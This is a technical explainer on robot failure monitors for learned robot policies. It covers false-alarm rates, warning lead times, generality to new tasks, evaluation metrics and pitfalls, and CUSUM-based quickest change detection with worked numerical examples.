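# Speed, false alarms and generality in robot failure monitors

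## What does a robot failure monitor do, and what is asked of it?

A failure monitor is software that watches a running robot and raises an alarm when it estimates that the robot is failing or will fail. It runs alongside the program that controls the robot. An alarm alone can't prevent a failure, so it triggers a fallback, which is a safe action such as stopping the arm, landing the drone elsewhere, or handing control to a person. A motor that cuts out when its current exceeds a limit follows the same pattern.

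Research has moved to robots whose behaviour comes from machine learning, because their failures are harder to foresee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes controllers that can go wrong when the lighting changes, an object has an unfamiliar shape or an instruction is reworded. Designers cannot predict all such cases, so a monitor usually has to work without a list of faults to look for.

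Users want a robot failure monitor to warn early enough to prevent damage, raise no alarm when nothing is wrong, and keep working with tasks, places and machines it was not tuned for.

### The robot under watch

A robot arm at a kitchen counter, with a camera above it, is given the instruction "put the mug on the shelf". The program that turns what the robot senses into movements is its policy, now usually a neural network trained on human demonstrations. A policy built on a large pretrained model that takes images and a written instruction is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes the policy as π(A | o), a probability distribution over actions A given an observation o, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints. Because the policy is a distribution, the robot may see the same counter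 twice and reach round a kettle on the left the first time and on the right the second, and both can be fine.

Most of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark of how slow computation affects VLAs, the policy outputs ten actions, the robot carries out the first five, and a new chunk replaces the rest. Carrying out fewer actions before replanning lets the robot react sooner but takes more computation, a trade-off that *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) describes. The number of actions carried out before replanning also determines how often a monitor that reads the chunks gets new input. If the arm performs ten actions a second and replans after every five, the monitor gets a new chunk every half second.

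A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. It succeeds if the mug reaches the shelf within the time limit and fails otherwise.

### One monitor, from sensing to fallback

Agia's dissertation contains a simple monitor. It relies on the expectation that, while a policy is in a familiar situation, each new plan should roughly agree with what remained of the previous one.

Each time the robot replans, the monitor samples a batch of action chunks from the policy, although the robot needs only one. If each chunk has ten actions and the robot carries out five before replanning, the last five actions of the old chunks cover the same time steps as the first five of the new ones. The monitor computes a statistical distance between these two sets of actions. The distance is small if both sets go left of the kettle, or if both split evenly between left and right, and large if the policy has switched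 from one side to the other. The failure score is the sum of these distances since the start of the rollout, so constant slight jitter raises it as well as one big jump.

To set the threshold, engineers let the robot complete the task a few dozen times, record the final score of each successful rollout, and choose the value that 95% of those scores fall below. In later runs, the alarm sounds as soon as the score exceeds the threshold, and the robot stops. Otherwise, the next chunk arrives and the cycle repeats.

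An arm that keeps switching between two paths will soon trip this alarm, but the alarm may miss an arm that confidently but wrongly puts the mug in the sink, because its successive plans agree with one another. In a set of simulated tests where most failures were of this second kind, the monitor caught only 44% of them. Agia therefore runs a second monitor alongside it, a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text) that reviews the video and judges whether the task is progressing.

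Other designs follow the same cycle but compute the score from different inputs. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the wider field, separates monitors that read the policy's internal activity from those that watch the robot from outside. Internal signals can reveal a problem before it is visible in the scene, but engineers must refit the monitor for each new policy. A monitor that watches from outside can be reused across policies.

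### Anomaly and failure, detection and prediction

An anomaly is a situation unlike those in which the robot is known to work, but it may not lead to a failure. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone monitor with two stages. The first stage is fast. It compares the current scene with a store of ordinary past scenes and flags anything that resembles none of them. The second stage determines whether the anomaly matters. For example, if there is burning debris on the landing zone, the drone should go to a grassy field instead, even though it is mechanically able to land on the debris. The drone continues its flight if the anomaly is harmless.

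A robot can also fail when nothing is anomalous. For example, its grip on a mug can slip even though the mug, the counter and the light are all as usual. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, sort rollouts by whether they are familiar or novel and by whether they succeed or fail. A good failure score should be higher for a failure in familiar surroundings than for a success in novel ones. A pure novelty detector tends to rank these two cases the other way round, so it raises false alarms on benign novelty, which is an anomaly that the robot handles successfully.

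Detecting a failure means recognising one that is under way, while predicting one means raising the alarm before it happens. Suppose a mug starts to slide in the gripper at 6.0 seconds, the alarm sounds at 6.4 and the mug hits the floor at 7.2. The detection delay is the time from the start of the slide to the alarm, 0.4 seconds. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the mug hitting the floor, 0.8 seconds. *ReAP* (2026) similarly computes one risk for the present state, as the camera shows it, and another for the state that the next proposed actions would produce. *ActProbe* (2026) aims to raise the alarm before a failure becomes visible, using only the actions that the policy outputs.

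The line between detecting a failure and predicting one is not always clear. Agia describes the two monitors above as detecting failures while they occur, yet defines their task as judging whether the policy will fail if it carries on, which is a forecast. The distinction depends on when a failure counts as having happened. A mug is dropped at a clear moment, but an arm that gets stuck formally fails only when time runs out, so an alarm long after it got stuck still precedes the "failure" and may look like a prediction. Alarms raised before a failure begins are also hard to interpret. In simulated tests in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that read all of a policy's internal activity gave 29 to 38% of its alarms on two groups of tasks before the simulator registered any onset of failure. Some of those alarms may have responded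 to real early signs and others may have been false alarms on rollouts that happened to fail later, but their timing alone is not enough to tell which.

### Four outcomes and their rates

Once a rollout is over, there are four possible verdicts on the monitor. Agia's test on a real robot pushing a chair gives small numbers to fill them in. Ten rollouts failed and ten succeeded, and the monitor that compares successive plans produced these counts:

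| | Rollout failed | Rollout succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at any point | true alarm: 8 | false alarm: 1 |
| No alarm | miss: 2 | correct silence: 9 |

The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts that trigger an alarm, here 8 in 10. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger one, here 1 in 10. With so few runs, one more false alarm would have doubled the false-alarm rate.

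A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate need to be read together. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale et al., 2026) tested ten variants of an earlier monitor on a task in which a robot arm swings a tray at full speed with a loose object on it. All ten caught every failure because they raised an alarm on every rollout, including the successful ones.

How often the robot fails also affects how likely an alarm is to be true. In the chair test, half the rollouts failed, and eight of the nine alarms were true. If the robot failed only once in twenty attempts, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 200 rollouts would include 10 failures and 190 successes, producing 8 true alarms and 19 false ones. About seven in ten alarms would be false, and that share would grow as the robot failed less often.

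The unit of the false-alarm rate needs the same care. At twenty checks a second, one false alarm per thousand checks comes to one every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour. The same monitor's false-alarm rate per rollout might be acceptable if rollouts last three seconds but far too high if they last ten minutes.

### The time budget

The four outcomes leave out whether a true alarm came early enough to be useful. After the first sign of trouble, the sensors must deliver their data, the monitor must compute its score, something must choose the fallback, and the robot must carry it out, all before damage becomes unavoidable.

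A mobile robot travelling at 2 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² has a braking distance of v²/2a = 4/8 = 0.5 m. If 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes act, the robot covers another 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m at full speed, which is more than half of the 1.1 m total. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance lost to delay grows only in proportion to it. The two are equal at 2.4 m/s for this robot. Below that speed, halving the delay with a faster monitor saves more distance than halving the braking distance with better brakes.

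A car's stopping distance splits in a similar way. In a worked example from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a car at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time needs 25.84 m to stop on dry asphalt and covers about half of that before braking begins. An automated car's reaction time includes the time its software takes to detect and classify what is ahead. When a person and a robot approach each other, their speeds add. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates that every additional 100 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the separation needed, about 14% of the original distance.

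Delays of that size are common. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a large VLA typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to produce its output, and a monitor that depends on that output has to wait for it. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of published monitors, correctly treats a feature computed from an image as available only when the computation ends, however early the camera took the picture.

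*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) uses this time budget to test whether warnings are useful. It requires a lead time equal to the reaction time plus the braking time plus a safety margin. For the robot above, that is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 seconds before any margin. This is cautious for a fixed obstacle. The robot needs 1.1 m to stop and covers that distance in 0.55 seconds at a steady 2 m/s, so a warning 0.55 seconds ahead would be just enough. The paper then classifies warnings as too early, actionable, too late or missed. On recordings of mobile robots among people and obstacles, one configuration of a general-purpose vision-language model warned before 84 of 86 unsafe events. Even when the test accepted warnings up to five seconds earlier than necessary, only 18 were actionable. Another 51 came earlier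 still, and 15 came too late for the robot to stop. The 84 also excludes every warning that was not followed by an unsafe event.

Sometimes a monitor should be judged by more than whether it stops the robot in time. When Shangguan and colleagues had an arm move a loose box quickly on a tray, the box could keep sliding after the arm halted, so the last useful moment for an emergency stop came before the box fell. They found that moment by repeating the same motion and stopping it at different times, and they counted any later alarm as an error. In one run, the box fell 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to last 1.2 seconds. When the arm instead slowed as the predicted risk rose, it kept the box on the tray and finished in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

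The deadline therefore depends on the fallback as much as on the failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulation by returning to saved moments of failed rollouts and trying different responses from each. It counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there was at least one half. When the policy carried on, 14 of 66 failed rollouts contained such a moment. With a short scripted recovery as a second option (freeze, let go if holding something, draw back, try again), 34 did. In the other 32, an alarm at any of the saved moments would not have given either response a good chance of finishing that attempt.

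### Where the demands collide

Römer and colleagues point to two useless extremes. A monitor that flags every rollout at the first step has a perfect detection time, and one that waits until the last step can be highly accurate but is too late for its warning to be useful. Real monitors fall between these extremes. Lowering the threshold makes the alarm come earlier but also flags rollouts that would have succeeded without intervention. Waiting for more evidence can remove some of those false alarms, but it leaves the robot less time to brake. Fitting the score closely to one robot and one task may make it more accurate there but more error-prone elsewhere, while a large general model that handles more settings may take longer to respond.

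## How are speed, false alarms and generality measured?

Researchers have several ways to measure each of speed, false alarms and generality, and a monitor can score very well on one measure and very poorly on another. Most papers report only two or three of these measures, so it helps to know what each one leaves out.

### False alarms per step, per rollout and per hour

The false-alarm rate per time step is the share of trouble-free steps on which the failure score exceeds the threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate per rollout as P(T ≤ H | success), where T is the time of the first alarm and H is the time limit.

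An operator can't tell from the false-alarm rate per step how often the robot will stop unnecessarily, because that also depends on how the false alarms are spread across rollouts. If every step had the same independent chance p of a false alarm, a successful rollout of n steps would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and twenty checks a second, as in the earlier example, a ten-second rollout has 200 checks and an 18% chance of a false alarm. But real scores change slowly from step to step, so false alarms cluster. Suppose ten checks exceed the threshold across 50 successful rollouts of 200 checks each, a rate of 0.1% per step. The rate per rollout is 2% if all ten fall in one rollout and 20% if they fall in ten different ones.

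A patrolling drone or a walking humanoid has no natural rollouts to count, so the useful figures are false alarms per hour and the mean time to false alarm, which is the average time before the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. If steps are independent, this mean is 1/p checks, or 50 seconds in the earlier example. Estimating these figures takes long recordings of ordinary operation. Fifty successful ten-second rollouts add up to just over eight minutes. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as about 22 an hour (the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the time observed). An hourly average also hides clustering, since a monitor that is silent all day and alarms constantly at dusk may have an acceptable average rate.

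### Accuracy without a clock

Plain accuracy, the share of rollouts that the monitor classifies correctly, is misleading when most rollouts end the same way. In *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of failure detection in long tasks, a VLA put two moka pots on a stove in only one of 50 attempts. A monitor that raised an alarm every time would be right in 49 of them, an accuracy of 98%. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm, so the same monitor would score ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also score 0.5.

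Balanced accuracy gives the missed-failure rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, even when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Different mixes of errors can also produce the same score. In one comparison by Römer and colleagues, two ways of setting the threshold both reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, but one raised false alarms on 16% of successful rollouts and the other on 35%.

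ROC-AUC does not require choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second across all thresholds. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Because the failure score changes during a rollout, researchers must first reduce it to one number, and Zhang and colleagues use its maximum.

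That maximum may come long after the mug has hit the floor. A high ROC-AUC over whole rollouts therefore means only that failed and successful attempts look different at some point. It also doesn't guarantee that engineers could have found a good threshold in advance.

*ActProbe* addresses the timing problem by computing ROC-AUC from the monitor's highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. On one set of simulated kitchen tasks, its monitor's ROC-AUC was 0.986 over the whole rollout but 0.769 over the first quarter. The early figure is a better measure of prediction, but a mug that slips in the last second may give no sign in the first quarter, so a perfect ROC-AUC may be impossible. Also, a quarter of a failed attempt that runs to the time limit is longer than a quarter of a quick success, which gives the monitor's score more time to rise.

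### When the alarm came

Normalised detection time is the time of the first alarm divided by the maximum length of the rollout, t/T. It runs from 0 to 1 and lets researchers average over tasks of different lengths, but it doesn't show how many steps passed before the alarm. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, a value of 0.3 would mean about 7 policy steps on the chair-pushing task, which had a maximum of 22, and 36 on a block-stacking task with a maximum of 120. It also doesn't account for when the trouble began. An alarm at 0.3 gets the same score whether the grip failed at 0.28, which would make the alarm prompt, or at 0.8, in which case the alarm may have been right by chance.

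Detection delay is the time from onset to alarm, and lead time is the time from alarm to failure. Together they add up to the time between onset and failure, which the monitor can't change. A negative delay means the alarm came before the recorded onset.

Bhardwaj and colleagues marked by hand the step at which failure began in each of 300 failed simulated rollouts. *FailureSpot* (2026) requires the monitor to find this step as well as determine whether the rollout fails. When an arm drifts gradually off course, two careful people could choose moments a second apart, which is longer than many of the delays being measured.

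The share of failures detected with enough lead time is a better summary than the mean lead time. Lead times of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 seconds have a mean of one second, but a robot that needs 0.8 seconds to react and brake would stop in time in only one of the four failures. Since "enough" depends on the fallback, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues argue for evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

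### Putting accuracy and speed into one number

Römer and colleagues propose a measure called timestep-wise accuracy. It treats the monitor as giving a verdict at every step: "this will succeed" until the alarm, and "this will fail" from then on. In a failed rollout of length T with an alarm at time t, the verdict is correct from t to T, which is a share (T − t)/T = 1 − t/T of the rollout. A caught failure therefore earns 1 minus its normalised detection time, and a missed failure earns 0. A successful rollout earns 1 if the monitor stays silent and 0 if it alarms at any point. The measure averages failures and successes separately and gives the two averages equal weight:

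TWA = ½ [ (1/P) Σ (1 − tᵢ/T) + TN/N ]

P is the number of failed rollouts, N the number of successful ones and TN the number of successful ones without an alarm. The sum runs over the caught failures. Writing D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate per rollout and d for the mean normalised detection time of caught failures, this becomes

TWA = ½ [ D(1 − d) + (1 − F) ]

The formula can be tried on three monitors that nobody would want to use for preventing failures:

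| Monitor | D | F | d | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms at once on every rollout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | ½(1 + 0) = 0.5 |
| Never alarms | 0 | 0 | none | 0.5 | ½(0 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Alarms only at the end of failed rollouts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | ½(0 + 1) = 0.5 |

The monitor that waits until the end has perfect balanced accuracy, but all three monitors have a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.5, which makes 0.5 the baseline for any result. In practice, one detector flagged every rollout of the chair-pushing task almost at the first step and scored 0.50. It measured how far the camera features lay from clusters of familiar ones. Averaged over five tasks, the seven monitors in that comparison scored between 0.56 and 0.65.

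The formula fixes the trade-off between speed and false alarms. For a monitor that catches 90% of failures, raising the alarm a tenth of a rollout earlier offsets a false-alarm rate 9 percentage points higher. That trade-off may suit a surgical robot but work badly in a warehouse where a person has to check every alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues let the user set the trade-off by choosing λ, and aim to minimise F + λ × (mean detection time).

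Another approach measures accuracy and speed separately. It measures accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of alarms that are true. F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and misses. The chair-pushing monitor with 8 true alarms, 1 false alarm and 2 misses has an F1 of 16/19 = 0.84. If the robot fails only once in twenty attempts, as in the earlier calculation, the same monitor produces 19 false alarms for its 8 true ones, and its F1 falls to 16/37 = 0.43. F1 values from test sets with different failure rates are therefore not comparable.

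*ActProbe* plots F1 against mean normalised detection time for many thresholds and summarises the curve by its hypervolume, which on a two-dimensional plot is an area. The area covers every combination of F1 and detection time that some point on the curve equals or beats on both measures, up to the corner where detection time is 1 and F1 is 0. For example, if a monitor has two settings, one with an F1 of 0.7 at time 0.3 and another with an F1 of 0.9 at time 0.6, the area is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.57.

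A hypervolume is hard to interpret without the curve and the failure rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm immediately on every rollout can score well. If half the rollouts fail, this monitor has a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Its detection time is 0, so its hypervolume is also 0.67, which is higher than that of the monitor with two sensible settings. If 90% of rollouts fail, its hypervolume rises to 0.95.

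*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) introduces another combined measure, AUCPDT, which joins precision, detection rate and detection time across all thresholds. Lower values are better. In its tests of six monitors on a real robot handling cups, the monitor that compares batches of successive plans had the best area under the precision–recall curve (recall is another name for the detection rate), at 0.98, but the worst AUCPDT, at 0.42. A check that compares only single plans, and needs less computation, had almost the same precision–recall area, 0.97, and a better AUCPDT, 0.28.

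### Ranking well and warning early

The gap between telling trouble from normal operation and raising an alarm in time is widest in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). A trained policy controlled the landing of a simulated spacecraft in runs of 500 steps. A disturbance began at step 166, leaving 334 steps to notice it. The nine kinds of disturbance included noisy sensors, a stuck engine and a gradual change in how the craft responds. Eight detectors were each fitted to 30 undisturbed runs, then scored 20 runs with each kind of disturbance.

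The benchmark's main measure is a matched-time AUROC (also written ROC-AUC), which compares the score at each step after the disturbance with the score at the same step of an undisturbed run. Matching is necessary because some scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. To check for this, Mittag and colleagues labelled undisturbed runs as though a disturbance had begun at step 166. One detector still separated the steps before and after that point with an AUROC of 0.812. Its AUROC on disturbed runs was 0.901 without matching and 0.539 with it, barely better than chance.

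The detector with the highest matched-time AUROC (0.874) predicts the craft's next state from its current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score. With its calibrated threshold, it took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm, counting a missed disturbance as 334 steps. It was the slowest of the eight detectors. For one kind of disturbance the average was exactly 334.0, so the detector gave no useful warning in any of the 20 runs. A detector that tracks simple statistics over a sliding window had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) and an average delay of 49.2 steps.

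AUROC measures only how often disturbed steps score higher than undisturbed ones. An alarm requires a score above a fixed threshold, which for the best-ranked detector was the largest error on held-out undisturbed data. Most disturbed steps scored higher than their undisturbed counterparts but still below this threshold. Lowering it would bring earlier alarms but also more false ones. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps would also trigger on 38% of undisturbed steps, averaged over the nine disturbances.

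The delays can't be compared fairly, because most of the other detectors used a more permissive threshold, set at a high percentile of normal scores. The benchmark also measures delay to the first alarm after the onset, so a detector that was already raising alarms before then can have a delay of zero. The results still show that ranking well and warning early are different abilities, and that the threshold determines how much good ranking leads to early warning.

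### Scores on new tasks

Researchers usually measure generality by comparing a monitor's score on seen tasks with its score on unseen ones. The seen-task test uses new attempts at tasks that were in the training data, while the unseen-task test uses tasks left out of training entirely. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained on three of their six tasks at a time and averaged the results over all 20 possible splits. Averaging prevents a lucky choice of easy tasks from deciding the result, though 20 splits of the same six tasks provide much less information than 20 new tasks would.

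A monitor's ROC-AUC can differ greatly between tasks covered in its training and unseen tasks. One monitor that learned what a VLA's internal activity normally looks like scored 0.904 when its training covered all six tasks and 0.634 on unseen ones. A monitor that measured the spread of the policy's proposed actions scored higher on unseen tasks, at 0.843 compared with 0.793.

A monitor may score well on seen tasks partly by recognising the task. The VLA that put the moka pots on the stove once in 50 attempts succeeded in all 50 attempts at putting cream cheese and butter in a basket, according to Zhang and colleagues. A monitor that gave every moka pot rollout a score of 1 and every basket rollout a score of 0 would have a ROC-AUC of (50 + 0.5)/51 = 0.99 pooled over both tasks, although it couldn't tell a good attempt at either task from a bad one. Computing the score separately for each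 task removes this effect, and reporting the worst task's score reveals poor performance that an average can hide.

"Unseen" tasks can still have much in common with the training tasks. In the kitchen tests of *ActProbe*, the seven held-out tasks used the same simulator, robot and policy as the 24 training tasks. ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay high on new tasks even if all the monitor's scores shift upwards and it constantly raises alarms at the old threshold. The false-alarm rate at the old threshold would reveal this.

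### Four traps

Detection time usually covers only the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor can score better by missing the difficult ones. Suppose monitor A catches three obvious failures out of ten, each at a normalised time of 0.1. Monitor B catches the same three just as fast and the other seven at 0.5. A's mean detection time is 0.1 and B's is 0.38, although B does at least as well on every failure. Counting each miss as 1 makes the means 0.73 and 0.38. Mittag and colleagues count misses this way, while Römer and colleagues put detection times in brackets when the monitor catches fewer than 40% of failures or stays silent on fewer than 40% of successes. As written, the objective F + λ × (mean detection time) has the same flaw, since it has no term for misses. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues also report in their experiments the share of failures caught by successive points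 in the rollout at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is harder to game.

Failed rollouts often last longer than successful ones, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out, so a monitor can detect failures from length alone. If a monitor alarmed at random on 1% of steps, it would flag 39% of successes lasting 50 steps and 63% of failures lasting 100. A monitor that waited until every successful attempt would have finished, then flagged any still running, could have perfect balanced accuracy. Agia found that a vision-language model similarly declared failure once the time limit had passed. Römer and colleagues concluded that monitors which add up their scores over the whole rollout detect failures mainly by their length. Elapsed time is legitimate evidence that a robot is stuck, and both *ActProbe* and Bhardwaj and colleagues include it in their scores. But a reader can't tell how much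 the rest of the monitor contributes unless the paper also tests a monitor that uses only elapsed time or compares scores at matched times.

A monitor looks better than it is when its settings are chosen by the same score that the paper reports. If fifteen equally good thresholds each had an independent random error of 0.05 in their measured accuracy, the best-scoring one would look about 0.09 better than it was. Real thresholds share the same test rollouts, so the inflation is smaller. For each method and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tried fifteen target false-alarm rates and kept the one with the best cross-validated balanced accuracy. The chosen targets ranged from 2% to 25%, a difference an operator would notice. Römer and colleagues averaged over ten calibration levels to avoid this kind of selection, but they chose the threshold type and time-window length that gave the best timestep-wise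 accuracy across their tasks. Both teams treated the competing methods in the same way, so the rankings should be less distorted than the absolute scores.

Some papers don't report time to alarm. Of six papers from 2025 and 2026 (Römer and colleagues, Bhardwaj and colleagues, Seligmann and colleagues, Mittag and colleagues, *ActProbe*, and Zhang and colleagues), only Zhang and colleagues have no such measure among their metrics, though they plot the alarms in a few example rollouts and report how long the monitor takes to compute. Six hand-picked papers can't give a rate for the field, but among them the lack of a common unit is the more widespread problem. Three use fractions of a rollout, one counts simulation steps from a known onset, and one includes time in a combined area. Agia reports detection times in seconds, which readers can compare with the time the robot needs to stop.

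## Why does earlier warning cost more false alarms?

Earlier warning leads to more false alarms for two reasons. First, a monitor's data are noisy, and an early alarm rests on less evidence. Second, the outcome is still partly undecided when an early alarm is raised, because a robot in difficulty may recover. The theory of quickest change detection gives a formula for how noise increases false alarms as warnings come earlier. A short argument about probabilities shows that the undecided outcome also increases them, even for a perfect monitor.

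### Adding up the evidence

Quickest change detection aims to raise an alarm soon after, but rarely before, the statistical pattern in a stream of measurements changes at an unknown moment. The field began in factory quality control (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, which detects small changes sooner.

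Page's method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let f(x) be the probability density of a failure score x when the robot is working normally, and g(x) its density when the robot is in trouble. The logarithm of their ratio is positive for scores more typical of trouble and negative for scores more typical of normal operation. CUSUM keeps a running total W, which starts at zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln[g(xₜ)/f(xₜ)])

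The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. In normal operation the added terms are negative on average, so W stays near zero. Without the floor at zero, an hour of normal operation would push W so far down that it would take a very long time to climb back up once a real problem began.

For example, suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and trouble raises the mean to 1. The logarithm then simplifies to x − ½, where x is the score, so a score of 1.3 adds 0.8 to the total and a score of 0.1 subtracts 0.4. The terms average −½ before the trouble and +½ after it.

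### The least possible delay

Gary Lorden, a Caltech mathematician, found the limit on how fast any such detector can be. In 1971 he proposed judging a detector by its worst-case average delay, which is the average number of steps from onset to alarm, given the least favourable onset time and the least favourable data before it. CUSUM's average delay is longest when the earlier data leave W at zero as the trouble starts.

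Let M be the mean time to false alarm, in steps. Among all detectors with at least this M, the smallest possible worst-case average delay is about

ln M / K(g‖f)

when M is large. K(g‖f) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[g(x)/f(x)] over troubled data, and it measures how much evidence each troubled sample adds. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the delay of CUSUM in this form. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts.

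The logarithm appears because the probability of a misleading run of data falls exponentially with its length. On normal data, the evidence counted from any given step has at most an e⁻ᵇ chance of ever reaching b. Raising b by ln 10, or about 2.3, makes false alarms about ten times rarer. After the onset, W rises by K per step on average, so this increase in b adds about 2.3/K steps to the delay.

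In the bell-curve example K is ½. If the monitor checks the score 50 times a second and may raise one false alarm an hour, M is 180,000 steps and ln M is 12.1. The minimum delay is about 24 steps, or 0.48 seconds. For one false alarm a week, M is about 30 million, ln M is 17.2 and the minimum delay is about 34 steps, or 0.69 seconds. Making false alarms 168 times rarer adds only 0.2 seconds to the delay. The mobile robot from the earlier braking example, which travels at 2 m/s, would cover another 0.4 m in that time.

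The same exponential makes false alarms much more frequent when the delay is very short. Lorden's formula leaves out smaller terms, and a more precise calculation for this example gives an average delay of 21 steps at one false alarm an hour and 31 steps at one a week. By that calculation, cutting the average delay to 10 steps (0.2 seconds) would produce a false alarm about every 16 seconds.

Weak trouble takes much longer to detect, because K is half the square of the shift in the mean. If trouble raised the mean by half a standard deviation instead of one, the shortest possible delay at one false alarm an hour would be about 97 steps, or 1.9 seconds. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in the raw data. Their detector was designed for exactly that shift and took about 500 samples to find it, which would be ten seconds at 50 samples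 a second.

### When the data differ from the design

These delays assume that f and g are right, but engineers estimate f from successful rollouts in a few settings and often have to guess g. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the rollouts used to judge a monitor should ideally come from the same distribution as the robot's real runs.

The CUSUM in the table is still the one designed for a shift from 0 to 1, with b set for exactly one false alarm an hour. Only the true mean of the scores changes.

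| True mean of the scores, in standard deviations | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (normal, as calibrated) | 1 hour |
| 0.1 | 9.6 minutes |
| 0.25 | 47 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.75 | 0.75 seconds |
| 1 (trouble, as assumed) | 0.42 seconds |

A standard approximation gives the times as (e^(−2δh) + 2δh − 1)/(2δ²) steps, where δ is the true mean minus ½ and h is b plus 1.17. When δ is zero, the time is h² steps.

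Each row could describe either a real failure or a harmless change. If a mean of 0.25 comes from a gripper slowly losing its hold, the alarm sounds 47 seconds after the trouble starts, probably long after the robot has dropped the mug. If it comes from harmless glare in a new kitchen, the monitor raises a false alarm every 47 seconds, or 77 an hour instead of the one the engineers planned for. CUSUM can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the scores, which are the same in both.

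Engineers can design a monitor to detect smaller shifts in its scores sooner, but this also makes it more sensitive to harmless changes. Suppose they design for a shift of 0.25 instead of 1 and raise the threshold to keep false alarms at one an hour. The delay for a true shift of 0.25 falls from 47 seconds to 4.9, while the delay for a full shift of 1 rises from 0.42 seconds to 0.78. But if normal scores drift up by 0.1, the new design gives a false alarm every 46 seconds, compared with every 9.6 minutes for the original. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) studies this kind of design, which guards against a range of possible distributions, and likewise predicts that it will be slower than a CUSUM built for the correct ones.

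Another option is to widen f until it covers every setting where the robot will work. If that doubled the standard deviation of both normal and troubled scores while trouble still raised the mean by 1, K would fall from ½ to ⅛, and the least delay at one false alarm an hour would rise from 0.48 to 1.9 seconds. More varied normal data therefore lengthens the delay in Lorden's formula by lowering K, because each sample provides less evidence of trouble.

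*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) states that an approximate CUSUM can work only if the average term added to W is negative before the change and positive after it. This means that normal data must be closer, as measured by divergence, to the assumed normal distribution than to the assumed troubled one, and the reverse must hold for troubled data.

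Overestimating the shift can violate this requirement. In one of their tests, where the true shift was 2.5, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 detected it, but those designed for 5 and 10 did not. The same can happen in the bell-curve example. If the assumed shift is m and the true shift is μ, the average term after the onset is m(μ − m/2), which drops to zero when m is twice μ.

### Dependent samples and gradual onsets

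Lorden's formula also assumes that samples are independent, but a robot's successive scores are usually similar. Suppose there are fifty samples a second and each normal score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, so that the correlation fades to about a third within 0.2 seconds. For a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the evidence per step then falls by a factor of (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19. The formula now gives a delay of about 460 steps, or nine seconds, though a sharp jump at the onset would provide some extra evidence and shorten this. An ordinary CUSUM that ignored the correlation would respond faster, but it would treat each chance run of high scores as many separate pieces of evidence and raise false alarms far more often than once an hour.

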